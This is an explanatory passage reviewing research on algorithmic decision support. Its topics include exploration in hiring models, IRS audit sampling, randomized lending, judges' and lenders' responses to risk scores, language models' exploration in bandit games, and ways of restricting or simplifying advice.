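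The last row of the table is an estimate because the recruiters never interviewed most of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues used three strategies to deal with this, each with different assumptions.

The simplest comparison uses only people who were interviewed, because their results are known. Li and colleagues trained another model to imitate the recruiters' choices and compared how well the different scores predicted hiring. The firm hired about 6% of the interviewees whom only the imitation model ranked in the top half, and 17% of those whom only the exploring model ranked there. This comparison may be unfair to the recruiters. If they were good at rejecting hopeless applicants, the comparison leaves out this skill, because those applicants were never interviewed.

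The second strategy produced the estimates in the table. It applies importance weighting to the interviewees whom a model would have chosen, using the estimated chance that a recruiter would interview someone with that record. This is valid only if the recruiters did not use helpful information missing from the data when choosing, which is plausible because they knew little beyond the application form.

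The third strategy checks this with a natural experiment. The firm assigned applications to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters were good at spotting hidden quality, the strict ones should have had better interviewees. They did not, which supports the reweighting.

Random assignment also makes it possible to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among these, the firm hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the firm would do better by following the model in borderline cases. The evidence is thin, because the difference of 2.2 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9. The result for the conventional model is similarly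 uncertain, but its scores differed more clearly by race and ethnicity. Among borderline applicants, 4.5% of its high scorers were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of its low scorers.

Courts that assign cases to judges at random can make the same comparison. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would have detained, so the court sees how those defendants behave after release without deliberate exploration. But it can't see this for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

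### What old applications cannot show

The recruiters decided who got an interview, so the exploring model could learn only from applicants whom they had also chosen. Li and colleagues give an example of why this matters. Suppose the model selects 50 theater majors, but the recruiters interviewed only five of them. If those five were typical, the model still learns accurately about theater majors, but more slowly. If the recruiters picked them for some hidden strength, the model overestimates theater majors and keeps selecting too many of them. This is the same problem as the judge's private information, and only the leniency test suggests that it is small here.

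The study also counts an applicant as good if the firm hired them, so its measure of quality reflects any prejudice in the firm's interviews. The models' scores predicted performance ratings at least as well as the recruiters' preferences did, but too few of the people hired had ratings to support a strong conclusion. If the firm had a fixed number of jobs, better screening would mainly have reduced the number of interviews needed to fill them, instead of tripling the number of people hired.

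The gain in diversity may not last. As the model collects more data on a group, its bonuses shrink, and it will keep selecting people from that group only if they do well. Part of the gain depends on using race and gender as inputs. When Li and colleagues removed them, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%, with only a small loss in yield. A conventional model with a quota to match the applicant pool did much worse, with a yield of about 10%. It had to pick roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch of 100, whether the batch contained several strong ones or none.

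A firm could avoid most of these uncertainties by dividing applications among recruiters, a conventional model and an exploring model, then interviewing the people each selected. Li and colleagues call this experiment the ideal comparison.

### Tax audits that also measure the tax gap

The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers each year, so Henderson and colleagues could test audit rules without guessing missing outcomes. They treated the sampled returns as the whole population. Every return had a known result, which they revealed only if a rule chose that return.

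Their own rule, which audits riskier returns more often and corrects for this with importance weights, is called Adaptive Bin Sampling. Each year it works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The agency may audit a set number of returns with the highest predictions outright.
3. A formula turns the predictions into risk scores. One setting controls how steeply the scores rise, and so how strongly the method favors risky returns.
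4. The method sorts returns with similar scores into bins.
5. For each remaining audit, it draws a bin with a probability proportional to the bin's average score, and then picks a return from that bin at random.
6. To estimate total underpayment, it divides each result by the probability that the method would select that return.

Suppose the agency has 600 audits and three bins, with average scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The low-risk bin contains 6,000 returns and gets about 60 audits, so each return has a 1% chance of being audited. The high-risk bin contains 1,000 returns and gets about 360 audits, so each has a 36% chance. A $10,000 finding adds $1 million to the estimate if it comes from the low-risk bin, but about $28,000 if it comes from the high-risk bin. The agency can limit such swings by setting a minimum audit probability for every bin, at the cost of some revenue.

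The table compares two versions of the method with three simpler ones. The fourth column shows how much the population estimate varied between runs, and the last shows how many audits found less than $200.

| | Money recovered | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
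| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Henderson and colleagues prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling because public agencies often need estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased. In this test, however, its estimates were typically off by 25% to 31%, counting both average error and spread, while the biased estimate from the mostly greedy rule with some random audits was off by about 10%. An agency that needed a single accurate estimate from 600 audits would have done better with the mostly greedy rule.

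The choice depends on the number of audits. The IRS's research program audits about 15,000 returns a year, 25 times as many as each rule could choose in the test. If the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of audits, as it usually does, a spread of 31% would fall to about 6%. Bias does not tend to shrink this way, and an agency cannot measure it without a random sample for comparison.

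The methods also differ in how much they burden honest taxpayers. More than half of the random audits found almost nothing, compared with 38% of those chosen by the two versions of Adaptive Bin Sampling. Using the same audits to raise revenue and measure underpayment therefore spares many people a pointless audit, although it still burdens those selected for learning.

### Loans approved at random

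A few lenders have gone further and lent to people they would normally have refused. In Nigeria, a company that offers small loans through a phone app selected 8% of its new applicants between August 2019 and February 2020, almost 47,000 people. It approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless it suspected fraud, and held the other half to its usual standard. For *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) interviewed 1,618 of the applicants by phone about three months later.

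The approvals raised total borrowing from the company by about $30 for each person whose score was too low. Automatic approval also improved people's reported well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly because they had fewer symptoms of depression. Björkegren and colleagues found no large effect, good or bad, on income, spending or the ability to cope with emergencies. A lender can learn from these results, but not from repayment records, whether the people it used to refuse were better off with a loan. But only a small fraction of applicants took part in the survey, and three months is too short to show whether repeated borrowing at high interest does harm later.

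The company could explore cheaply and quickly because its loans were small and short. The average first loan in the survey sample was about $15, and loans were usually due after 28 days. Estimating a group's repayment rate to within five percentage points takes about 320 loans. At $15 each, the company would lose less than $5,000 even if nobody repaid. A mortgage lender would risk far more on each loan and wait years for the results.

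Across the survey sample, including people who met the usual standard, 7% of loans ended in default and 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. At interest rates of 15% to 22% a month, a lender that recovers nothing from defaulters needs 82% to 87% of its loans repaid to break even before running costs. The overall repayment rate of 93% was comfortably above this level. To decide whether its cut-off was too strict, the company would need to look separately at the people below it.

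In South Africa, another lender explored only near its cut-off, by randomly selecting applications it had narrowly rejected and encouraging its loan officers to approve them. *Expanding Credit Access* follows the applicants through household surveys, repayment records and credit reports one and two years later. The extra loans benefited borrowers significantly in many parts of their lives, and there was some evidence that the lender profited from them, which suggests that its old standard had been too strict.

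Exploring near the cut-off costs less than approving people with any score, because the lender already expects these applicants to be almost good enough. A lender could repeat the experiment after each change and lower its cut-off step by step as long as the new loans were profitable. This would miss any group of good borrowers far below the cut-off if the applicants in between were bad risks, as with the second profitable range in Kilbertus and colleagues' simulation. The Nigerian design would find such a group because it approves people with any score.

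The South African officers could still refuse the applications that the lender had selected. To learn whether lending to such applicants is profitable, the lender should therefore compare everyone it selected with everyone it did not select, rather than study only the loans its officers approved.

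## How judges, lenders and others respond to algorithmic advice

The South African loan officers could refuse the applications their lender had picked for exploration, and people with the final say often do refuse. A few studies of courts and lenders have tested whether such refusals improve or worsen decisions.

### Too much reliance and too little

A person relies on advice when it changes or settles their decision. Over-reliance is following advice when the person's own decision would have been better, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that would have improved the decision. Counting how often someone follows a program's advice does not measure either one.

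Suppose a program gives the right advice in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two loan officers each follow it 80 times. The first overrules the 20 wrong recommendations and gets every case right. The second overrules 20 recommendations at random. About 16 of those were right, so this officer gets about 68 cases right, fewer than the program alone.

Experts and novices tend to make opposite errors, according to research that Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) review in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice.

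Researchers can apply these definitions only if they know which decision was right. Courts learn this for only some of the people who come before them, so measuring reliance in court requires a special study design.

### Scores in randomly chosen hearings

In the Dane County trial, the judge received the PSA scores and recommendation for a random half of the hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In the other half, the judge decided without them, but the researchers could still calculate what the formula would have recommended. The final version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis, published in September 2025, covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The table uses their counts for each combination of recommendation and decision.

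| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When the judge did not see the algorithm's recommendations, the judge's decisions matched them 70% of the time. Seeing them raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The recommendations changed who had to pay cash bail but had little effect on how many people did.

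To find out whether these changes were improvements, the researchers had to count two kinds of error. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, which appears in the record. The other is requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, which nobody can observe.

Randomization solves this problem. Because chance decided which hearings came with scores, both halves should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, in which case the record shows that they stayed out of trouble, or unnecessary cash bail. If one half has more of these people on signature bonds, it must have equally fewer on unnecessary cash bail.

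For example, suppose each half has 1,000 hearings. With scores, 600 people get a signature bond and commit no new crime, compared with 580 without scores. The scores must have prevented 20 unnecessary cash bails, although nobody knows how many there were in either half. If signature bonds followed by a new crime also rose from 190 to 200, the scores reduced total errors by 10.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error or in the total. This was true for the whole sample and for men, women, white and non-white arrestees separately. The judge followed the recommendations somewhat more often, but there is no sign that this improved the decisions.

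Like methods that use a score as an instrument, this one assumes that the recommendation affects an arrestee only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail, although the formula also recommended a level of supervision. It also assumes that scores shown in one hearing do not affect decisions in later ones. A judge might have learned from the scores which facts to weigh and used this knowledge in hearings without scores, in which case the trial would understate how much the judge learned from them.

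### What the formula would have done alone

The formula did not make the decision in any hearing, so its accuracy is harder to determine. When the judge and the formula agreed, however, they made the same errors. When the formula recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the record shows who was right. This is unknown only in the 8% of cases where the judge imposed cash bail and the formula would not have. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range of results that these cases allow.

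Even under the assumptions most favorable to it, the formula would have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. Its total error rate was significantly higher when the outcome was a missed court date or a new violent crime. For new crimes of any kind, the overall comparison was inconclusive, although the formula did significantly worse for non-white arrestees. Llama 3, an older language model given the same inputs as the formula, was also too harsh.

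How much weight to give each kind of error is a value judgment. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the data favor the judge if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. The data do not favor the formula at any ratio they tested.

The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A stricter cut-off produces more unnecessary cash bail however good the ranking is, so these results do not show that the formula ranks people badly. The county could have kept the scores and raised the cut-off for recommending cash bail.

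### Why the outcomes did not change

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in their report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that the scores moved decisions modestly in the recommended direction. For example, among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the scores and 58% when the judge did not. But across all the trial's cases, new crimes followed 28% of hearings with scores and 27% of hearings without them, a difference well within chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

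Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the scores predicted poorly in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. But this comparison includes only people who spent at least a day out of jail. If the judge released high-scoring people mostly when something at the hearing was reassuring, the scores would look less predictive than they were.

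The second explanation is that cash bail has little effect on misconduct. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrestees, or 50 in every 1,000, would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. Even if the scores led to the right decision for ten more of those 50, the rate of misconduct would fall by only one percentage point.

Poor prediction could explain both why outcomes did not change and why accuracy did not improve. Weak deterrence could explain only the first, because Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as right or wrong according to how the person would behave on a signature bond, whether or not cash bail would have prevented misconduct.

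Dane County began printing scores for all eligible defendants in custody on January 3, 2020, according to a county memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The experiment's final report came four years later. By ending the randomization, the county lost the comparison group that would have shown whether its judges were learning to use the scores better.

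### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The judge in Dane County did better than the formula on some measures, but most of the judges in a 2023 study did worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a locally developed risk score and often overrule its recommendations.

Their method separates skill from leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have produced a rate of 16%, the judge's overrides raised misconduct by two percentage points. A judge who disagreed with the algorithm only about how many people to release would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

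By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The numbers depend on how Angelova and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes for detained defendants. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could compare lenient judges with strict ones, then extrapolate to defendants whom even lenient judges detain. With no assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers got results similar to their main ones when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed a range for everyone else, which makes the finding more credible.

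Different methods may explain much of the contrast with the Dane County findings. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the formula with the cut-off the county had chosen, so its strictness worsened the formula's results. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cut-off to match each judge, so their results depended only on how the algorithm ranked defendants. A court's algorithm could therefore rank people better than most of its judges do, and the court could still get worse decisions by following every recommendation.

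The better and worse judges had similar experience and overruled the algorithm about equally often, for defendants with similar records, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to aggravating factors noted in the pretrial report. In a survey, they also rated demographic factors such as race as more important in setting bail, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

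The worse judges also learned the wrong lessons from experience. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct rates. One bad result can lead a judge to make the same mistake as the lender.

In the same city, a pretrial officer can also recommend overriding the algorithm before the judge sees the report. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley 2024), an ethnographic study of such officers, traces their overrides to personal, professional and organizational pressures. A log that records only "override" omits these reasons, so an algorithm that treats every override as a sign of private information will often make incorrect inferences.

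Agreement can be equally ambiguous, because a judge may follow a recommendation without finding it informative. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For instance, if a released person commits a crime, the judge may face more blame for having released them against the recommendation than for having followed it.

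### Advice that loses its influence

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judicial risk assessment, conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions in US courts. One analysis they cite combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending 15% lower when courts used risk assessment. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the Dane County trial, which had a stronger design, found no such benefit.

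The scores are only moderately accurate. Researchers often measure accuracy by the chance that a person who will reoffend or miss court has a higher score than one who will not. Random scores would achieve 50%, and perfect scores 100%. In one systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools, including the PSA, achieved between 64% and 73%. A judge with good private information can therefore have sound reasons to depart from the scores quite often.

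Virginia gives its judges a risk score at sentencing, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. As a result, the scores led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In a simulation, following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration and shortened sentences but slightly increased reoffending.

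These departures may reflect judges' other goals rather than under-reliance, and Stevenson and Doleac think the pattern they found suggests this. A sentence is also supposed to punish and deter, which the score does not measure. But race predicted some of the departures, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences, and this is hard to defend as a legitimate goal.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that the Virginia score's influence on judges declined over time, which they take as reassurance that judges are not becoming dependent on algorithms. The judges may have tried the advice, found it of little use and sensibly gone back to their own judgment. But people can also stop following advice without learning anything about its quality.

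In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants made a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI and never found out whether they or the AI had been right. Although the advice was always appropriate, people who considered themselves experts accepted less of it as the session went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing recommendations against one's own views. The decline was smaller when the AI gave no advice on a random subset of decisions. In that case, self-described experts accepted more of the advice they did receive, while other people tended to accept less.

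Feedback might prevent some of this. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that people who see the correct answer after each case can learn how accurate they and the AI are, and how to combine the AI's judgment with their own. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that people in one laboratory study predicted reoffending fairly well when they received immediate feedback, and that people in studies without it did considerably worse. A judge waits months for such feedback and never gets it for defendants who stay in jail, so courts are a poor place to learn when to trust a score.

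### Lenders who could adjust a credit score

The best field evidence from finance comes from an experiment that gave lenders more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for suppliers who sell to them on credit. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late and recommends a credit limit. The study included 428 suppliers and almost 500,000 customers.

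A random half of the lenders received a slider that started at the recommended limit, with instructions to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the score and the recommendation. Lenders could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, but the gap between recommended and actual lending grew 18% more among those with the slider.

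The slider group's customers later paid better, and their credit scores improved more. However, credit risk improved only among very opaque borrowers (private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts). The two groups did equally well with public companies and with private firms that had social media accounts. The lenders' knowledge helped where the machine had little information, much like a judge's knowledge of facts outside the file.

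When several lenders with the slider competed for the same customer, they took on worse credit risks but also gained more sales orders. These overrides may have been good decisions for a supplier that wants to keep its customers, even though they look like under-reliance on the model when judged by repayment alone. The model predicts late payment and does not account for future sales, so a supplier that checked its staff's overrides only against repayment would discourage some profitable ones.

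The slider did not lead lenders to extend more credit overall. They raised some limits and lowered others, and the increases were larger on average than the cuts. Each increase is also a small exploration, because Credit2B collects payment data every month and can see how a customer handles a limit that its model would not have recommended. But experienced lenders do not choose at random which customers to favor, so these data have the same bias as data on loans that an officer picks after talking to applicants.

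Costello and colleagues caution that their experiment was short, that they could not observe the lenders' incentives, and that results may differ for other kinds of lending. They also did not test the best model against the best lender. Since 2019, models have become much better at using unstructured information, so there may now be fewer borrowers about whom a person has more information than the model.

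### Language models in bandit games

These field studies cannot show whether advice makes people more or less willing to explore, because court and lending records do not identify which decisions were experiments. In a laboratory bandit game, the researcher controls the rewards and sees every choice, so exploration is easier to recognize. Psychologists distinguish between random exploration, where people vary their choices unpredictably, somewhat as epsilon-greedy does, and directed exploration, where they pick an option because they are uncertain about it, as UCB does.

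Many people now ask language models for advice, so it matters how these models explore. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 play a game with two planets, X and Y, where each trip might find gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 trips under each set of conditions.

In one version, each planet had gold on 25% of trips. With the least random settings, DeepSeek chose the same planet on at least 80% of trips in 97% of its games. Gemini-2.5 did so in 95% of its games and GPT-4.1 in 90%. After finding no gold, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9%. The models almost always started with planet X, and an early success was often enough to keep them there. People in an earlier study divided their trips much more evenly between the planets.

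Staying on a planet despite failures did not reduce how much gold the models found, because the two planets were equally good. In the other version, planet X had gold on 75% of trips and planet Y on 25%. At their best settings, the models found gold on about 73 or 74 trips out of 100, close to the 75 expected from always choosing X. But they tended to try X first, so this version did not test whether they could recover from a bad start. A model that started on Y and switched after only 3% of failures would stay there for about 44 trips on average.

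Making the models' output more random did not produce useful exploration. At the highest randomness setting, Gemini-2.5 found gold on only about 50 trips in the second version. Wang and colleagues blame invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid, which could explain just a small part of the drop. The larger problem was that the model left its current planet after half of its failures and a third of its successes.

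The models also had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for reasoning. In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much reasoning helps. They compared GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with three models that reason before answering: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. They also used records of people who had played the same games.

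In the simpler game, with two options whose average rewards stayed the same for ten rounds, reasoning raised the models' directed exploration to about the human level. The harder game had four options whose rewards drifted over 300 rounds, so a player had to keep rechecking options that had looked poor earlier. Reasoning helped there too, and sometimes brought the models' regret close to people's. But the models still directed their exploration less effectively than people did, and people had lower regret than both the models and the standard bandit algorithms in the comparison.

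All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Because reasoning alone changed the results so much, they are a poor guide to how current models explore. A company that wants a current model as an adviser could test it on the planet game in an afternoon, preferably with the better planet listed second.

### The missing experiment

In both studies, the models played alone. Zhang and colleagues compared them with people who also played alone, and Wang and colleagues left the effect on a human partner to future research. In the assistive bandit experiments of Chan and colleagues, the machine had a simulated partner. None of these experiments measured whether advice makes a real person explore more or less.

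Algorithmic advice could make people explore more or less. If an adviser settles early on one option, the person could do the same, and their agreement would then look like confirmation of the adviser's choice. An adviser that sometimes recommends a neglected option could lead the person to try more options. But the person might also explore less on their own because they leave the experimenting to the adviser, even while the pair together explores more.

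An experiment could separate these effects by having people play a bandit game alone, with an adviser that always recommends the same option, or with one that recommends options at random. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar comparison between biased and randomized advisers. Researchers would count how often people return to options they have rarely tried, then remove the adviser for the last rounds and count again. If people who had an adviser then explored less than those who always played alone, the advice would have weakened their own habit of exploring.

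## Choosing how much freedom to leave the person

An adviser can vary how much of the decision it leaves to the person, as well as which option it recommends. It can suggest one action, report a score, put the case in a broad category, permit only some actions, or give no advice. A few researchers have compared these forms of advice in experiments.

People who are free to use advice as they like often waste much of it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how much of the useful information in a task ended up in people's decisions. AI predictions alone contained about 65% of the possible value. People's decisions captured about 15% without the predictions and only about 30% with them.

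### Narrowing the set of actions

One response is to restrict what the person may do. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, describe a system for tasks that take a series of decisions. Each decision has four steps:

1. A trained AI agent scores every available action, and the system rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1.
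2. The system draws a small random number and adds it to every score except the highest.
3. It opens all actions whose scores are now within ε of the highest, and closes the rest.
4. The person picks one of the open actions.

The parameter ε sets how much freedom the person has. When ε is 1, the person can choose any action, and when it is 0, the person is almost always limited to the action the agent ranks highest.

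Suppose a firefighter can treat one of four burning areas, which the agent scores at 1.00, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.30. If ε is 0.10, the first two are open. The third opens only if the random number is at least 0.02, which happens about 5% of the time with the settings used in the study. It opens about 32% of the time if ε is 0.11, and always opens if ε is 0.12. Without the random number, the third area would never open if ε were below 0.12 and would always open from 0.12 up.

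Because of this gradual change, people's average results also vary smoothly with ε. A trial at one value therefore gives evidence about nearby values, so a bandit algorithm can search the range without testing every point. The algorithm splits the range in half and has people do the whole task several times with ε at the midpoint of each half. It drops any interval whose average is clearly too low, splits the others in half, and repeats with more trials for each. Straitouri and colleagues judge the search by how close its final choice comes to the best ε. Unlike regret, this measure does not count losses during the search.

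Their guarantees are too weak to be useful at the settings they tested, so the case for the method rests on the experiment. The proven limit on how fast performance can change barely constrains how much it can differ between values of ε more than about 0.0001 apart, so they used a much lower limit.

### The wildfire game

The experiment used a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end. The agent had been trained on 150,000 simulated games. Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people to play ten games each, with different values of ε.

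People did best with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12. Their average reward was then 29.65% higher than that of people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the agent's. The reward is a penalty for each tile that catches fire, so these percentages are reductions in damage. If unaided people lost 50 tiles per game, for example, the agent would lose about 36 and people using the system about 35.

Most of the improvement over unaided people therefore came from the agent. The further gain over the agent alone was small but statistically significant, and it appeared at several values of ε. It may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked the best range after seeing the results.

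In a replay of the players' results, the search algorithm found good values of ε with fewer trials than a method that tested 100 evenly spaced values. It still needed a lot of data. The illustrated run had a budget of 30,000 games, almost twice as many as people had played.

### Why a court or bank is different

In the game, the agent saw everything the player saw. A judge or loan officer often has information the program lacks, which could make their choice among the actions left open more valuable. But without that information, the program is also more likely to rule out the right action.

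Many decisions also have only two options. A program allowed to narrow the choice between a signature bond and cash bail can only leave both open or make the decision itself, which is close to deferral. The method is more useful when there are many options, such as different loan amounts or treatments.

Closing actions also prevents exploration and can lead to the lender's mistake, because nobody can try an action that the program has wrongly ranked far below the best. The random numbers in step 2 do not help much. In the study they were almost never larger than 0.04, so they opened only actions that had narrowly missed the cut.

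### When the right option is missing

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study programs that give a person a short list of possible answers and require them to choose from it. This restriction harms a decision if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. They show how to estimate this harm before anyone uses the system.

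Suppose unaided people label 770 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and the program's list would leave out the right label for 30 of these. If removing wrong labels never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the system would harm exactly 30 of the 1,000 decisions, or 3%.

Nobody can verify that assumption, because it compares what the same person would do with two different lists. An experiment can test a weaker assumption, that removing wrong labels does not make people less accurate on average. A shorter list could then mislead some people even though it contains the right label, but it would have to help at least as many others. If the list contains the right label for 180 of the 230 pictures that people got wrong alone, it can help with at most those 180, so it can mislead people on at most 180 others. The total harm is then between 3% and 21%.

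A designer can use such estimates to set a limit, such as harming at most 1% of decisions, and lengthen the lists until past cases suggest that the system meets it. A 1% limit requires at least 99 past cases, even if none of them shows harm.

Straitouri and colleagues tested this, under the stronger assumption, on noisy pictures that people had to sort into 16 categories. Every version that removed options caused some harm, and the versions with the highest accuracy exceeded the 1% limit. The limit applies only to average harm, so the harm could still fall mostly on one group of people.

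The method also needs the right answer for every past case, whatever the person decided. Labeled image datasets meet this requirement, but bail and lending records do not, because of selective labels.

### Why less detail can help

A program can also leave every action open but show the person less information. In *Calibrated Coarsening* (2025), Dreyfuss and Hoong propose replacing a detailed risk score with a few broad categories, usually two. This can only help someone who reasons imperfectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that extra information can make decisions worse when people don't notice that two pieces of evidence overlap. For example, a loan officer who has read the same application as the program counts it twice if they treat their own impression as separate evidence.

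Suppose the score is the program's estimate of the chance of repayment, and the officer's impression adds no information. The officer should approve if the score is above 50, but instead averages the score with their own estimate and approves if the result is above 50. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the officer can infer an average score of 75 from the message "above 50" and 25 from "below 50".

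| Officer's estimate | Program's score | Right decision | Officer who sees the score | Officer who sees only the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | approve | 47.5, refuses | 57.5, approves |
| 60 | 45 | refuse | 52.5, approves | 42.5, refuses |
| 20 | 90 | approve | 55, approves | 47.5, refuses |

In the first two rows, the message corrects the officer's decision because it groups a borderline score with stronger ones. In the third, it causes an error by hiding how strong the score is. Whether the message helps overall depends on how often the officer has an extreme opinion. If the officer's estimates are spread evenly between 25 and 75, whatever the score, the officer decides wrongly in 12.5% of cases when shown the full score and in none when shown only the message. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the error rate is 25% either way.

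### Where to put the threshold

If the designer knew the officer's estimate in each case, a threshold tailored to that case would always do at least as well as the full score. Usually the designer does not know it. Moving a single threshold for all cases then changes which decision the message favors for borderline scores. It also changes who follows the message, because a higher threshold makes "above" more convincing and "below" less so.

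Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the second effect is small if slightly shifting the threshold would change whether people follow the message in only a few cases. If the cases in which people follow the message are also typical of all cases, the best threshold is close to the score at which someone who knew only the score would be indifferent. For a lender, that is the break-even repayment rate. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it is 50%.

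The proof compares only ways of splitting the score in two. It does not guarantee that the best split beats the full score when the designer does not know the officer's estimates, which would have to be tested by experiment.

### A test with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real loan applications with known outcomes, ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision.

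| What the specialist saw with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.8% |
| The program's full score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

The threshold of 50, which the theory had predicted, did significantly better than every other condition. The specialists also decided about 7% faster with it than with the full score. Neither the full score nor the other two thresholds did significantly better than no advice, so simplifying the score helped only when the threshold was right. Since errors in both directions were equally bad, telling the specialists whether the score was above or below 50 amounted to recommending that they approve or refuse.

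Following the program every time would have been right in 82% of cases, and approving everyone would have been right in 66%. The specialists had no useful information that the program lacked, so departing from its advice tended to lower their accuracy. The full score is more useful to an officer who has private information. If an applicant has just lost a job, for example, it matters whether the score before that news was 51 or 95. Dreyfuss and Hoong wrote in 2025 that they were running further experiments in which people have such information.

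They also cite an opposing result from Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, who found that simplifying an AI's score did not help online participants who were checking facts. A bank should therefore test the idea on its own officers before adopting it. Courts already simplify their scores, often by rule of thumb. Dane County, for example, could have tested several cut-offs for recommending cash bail.

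### Learning which support suits each person

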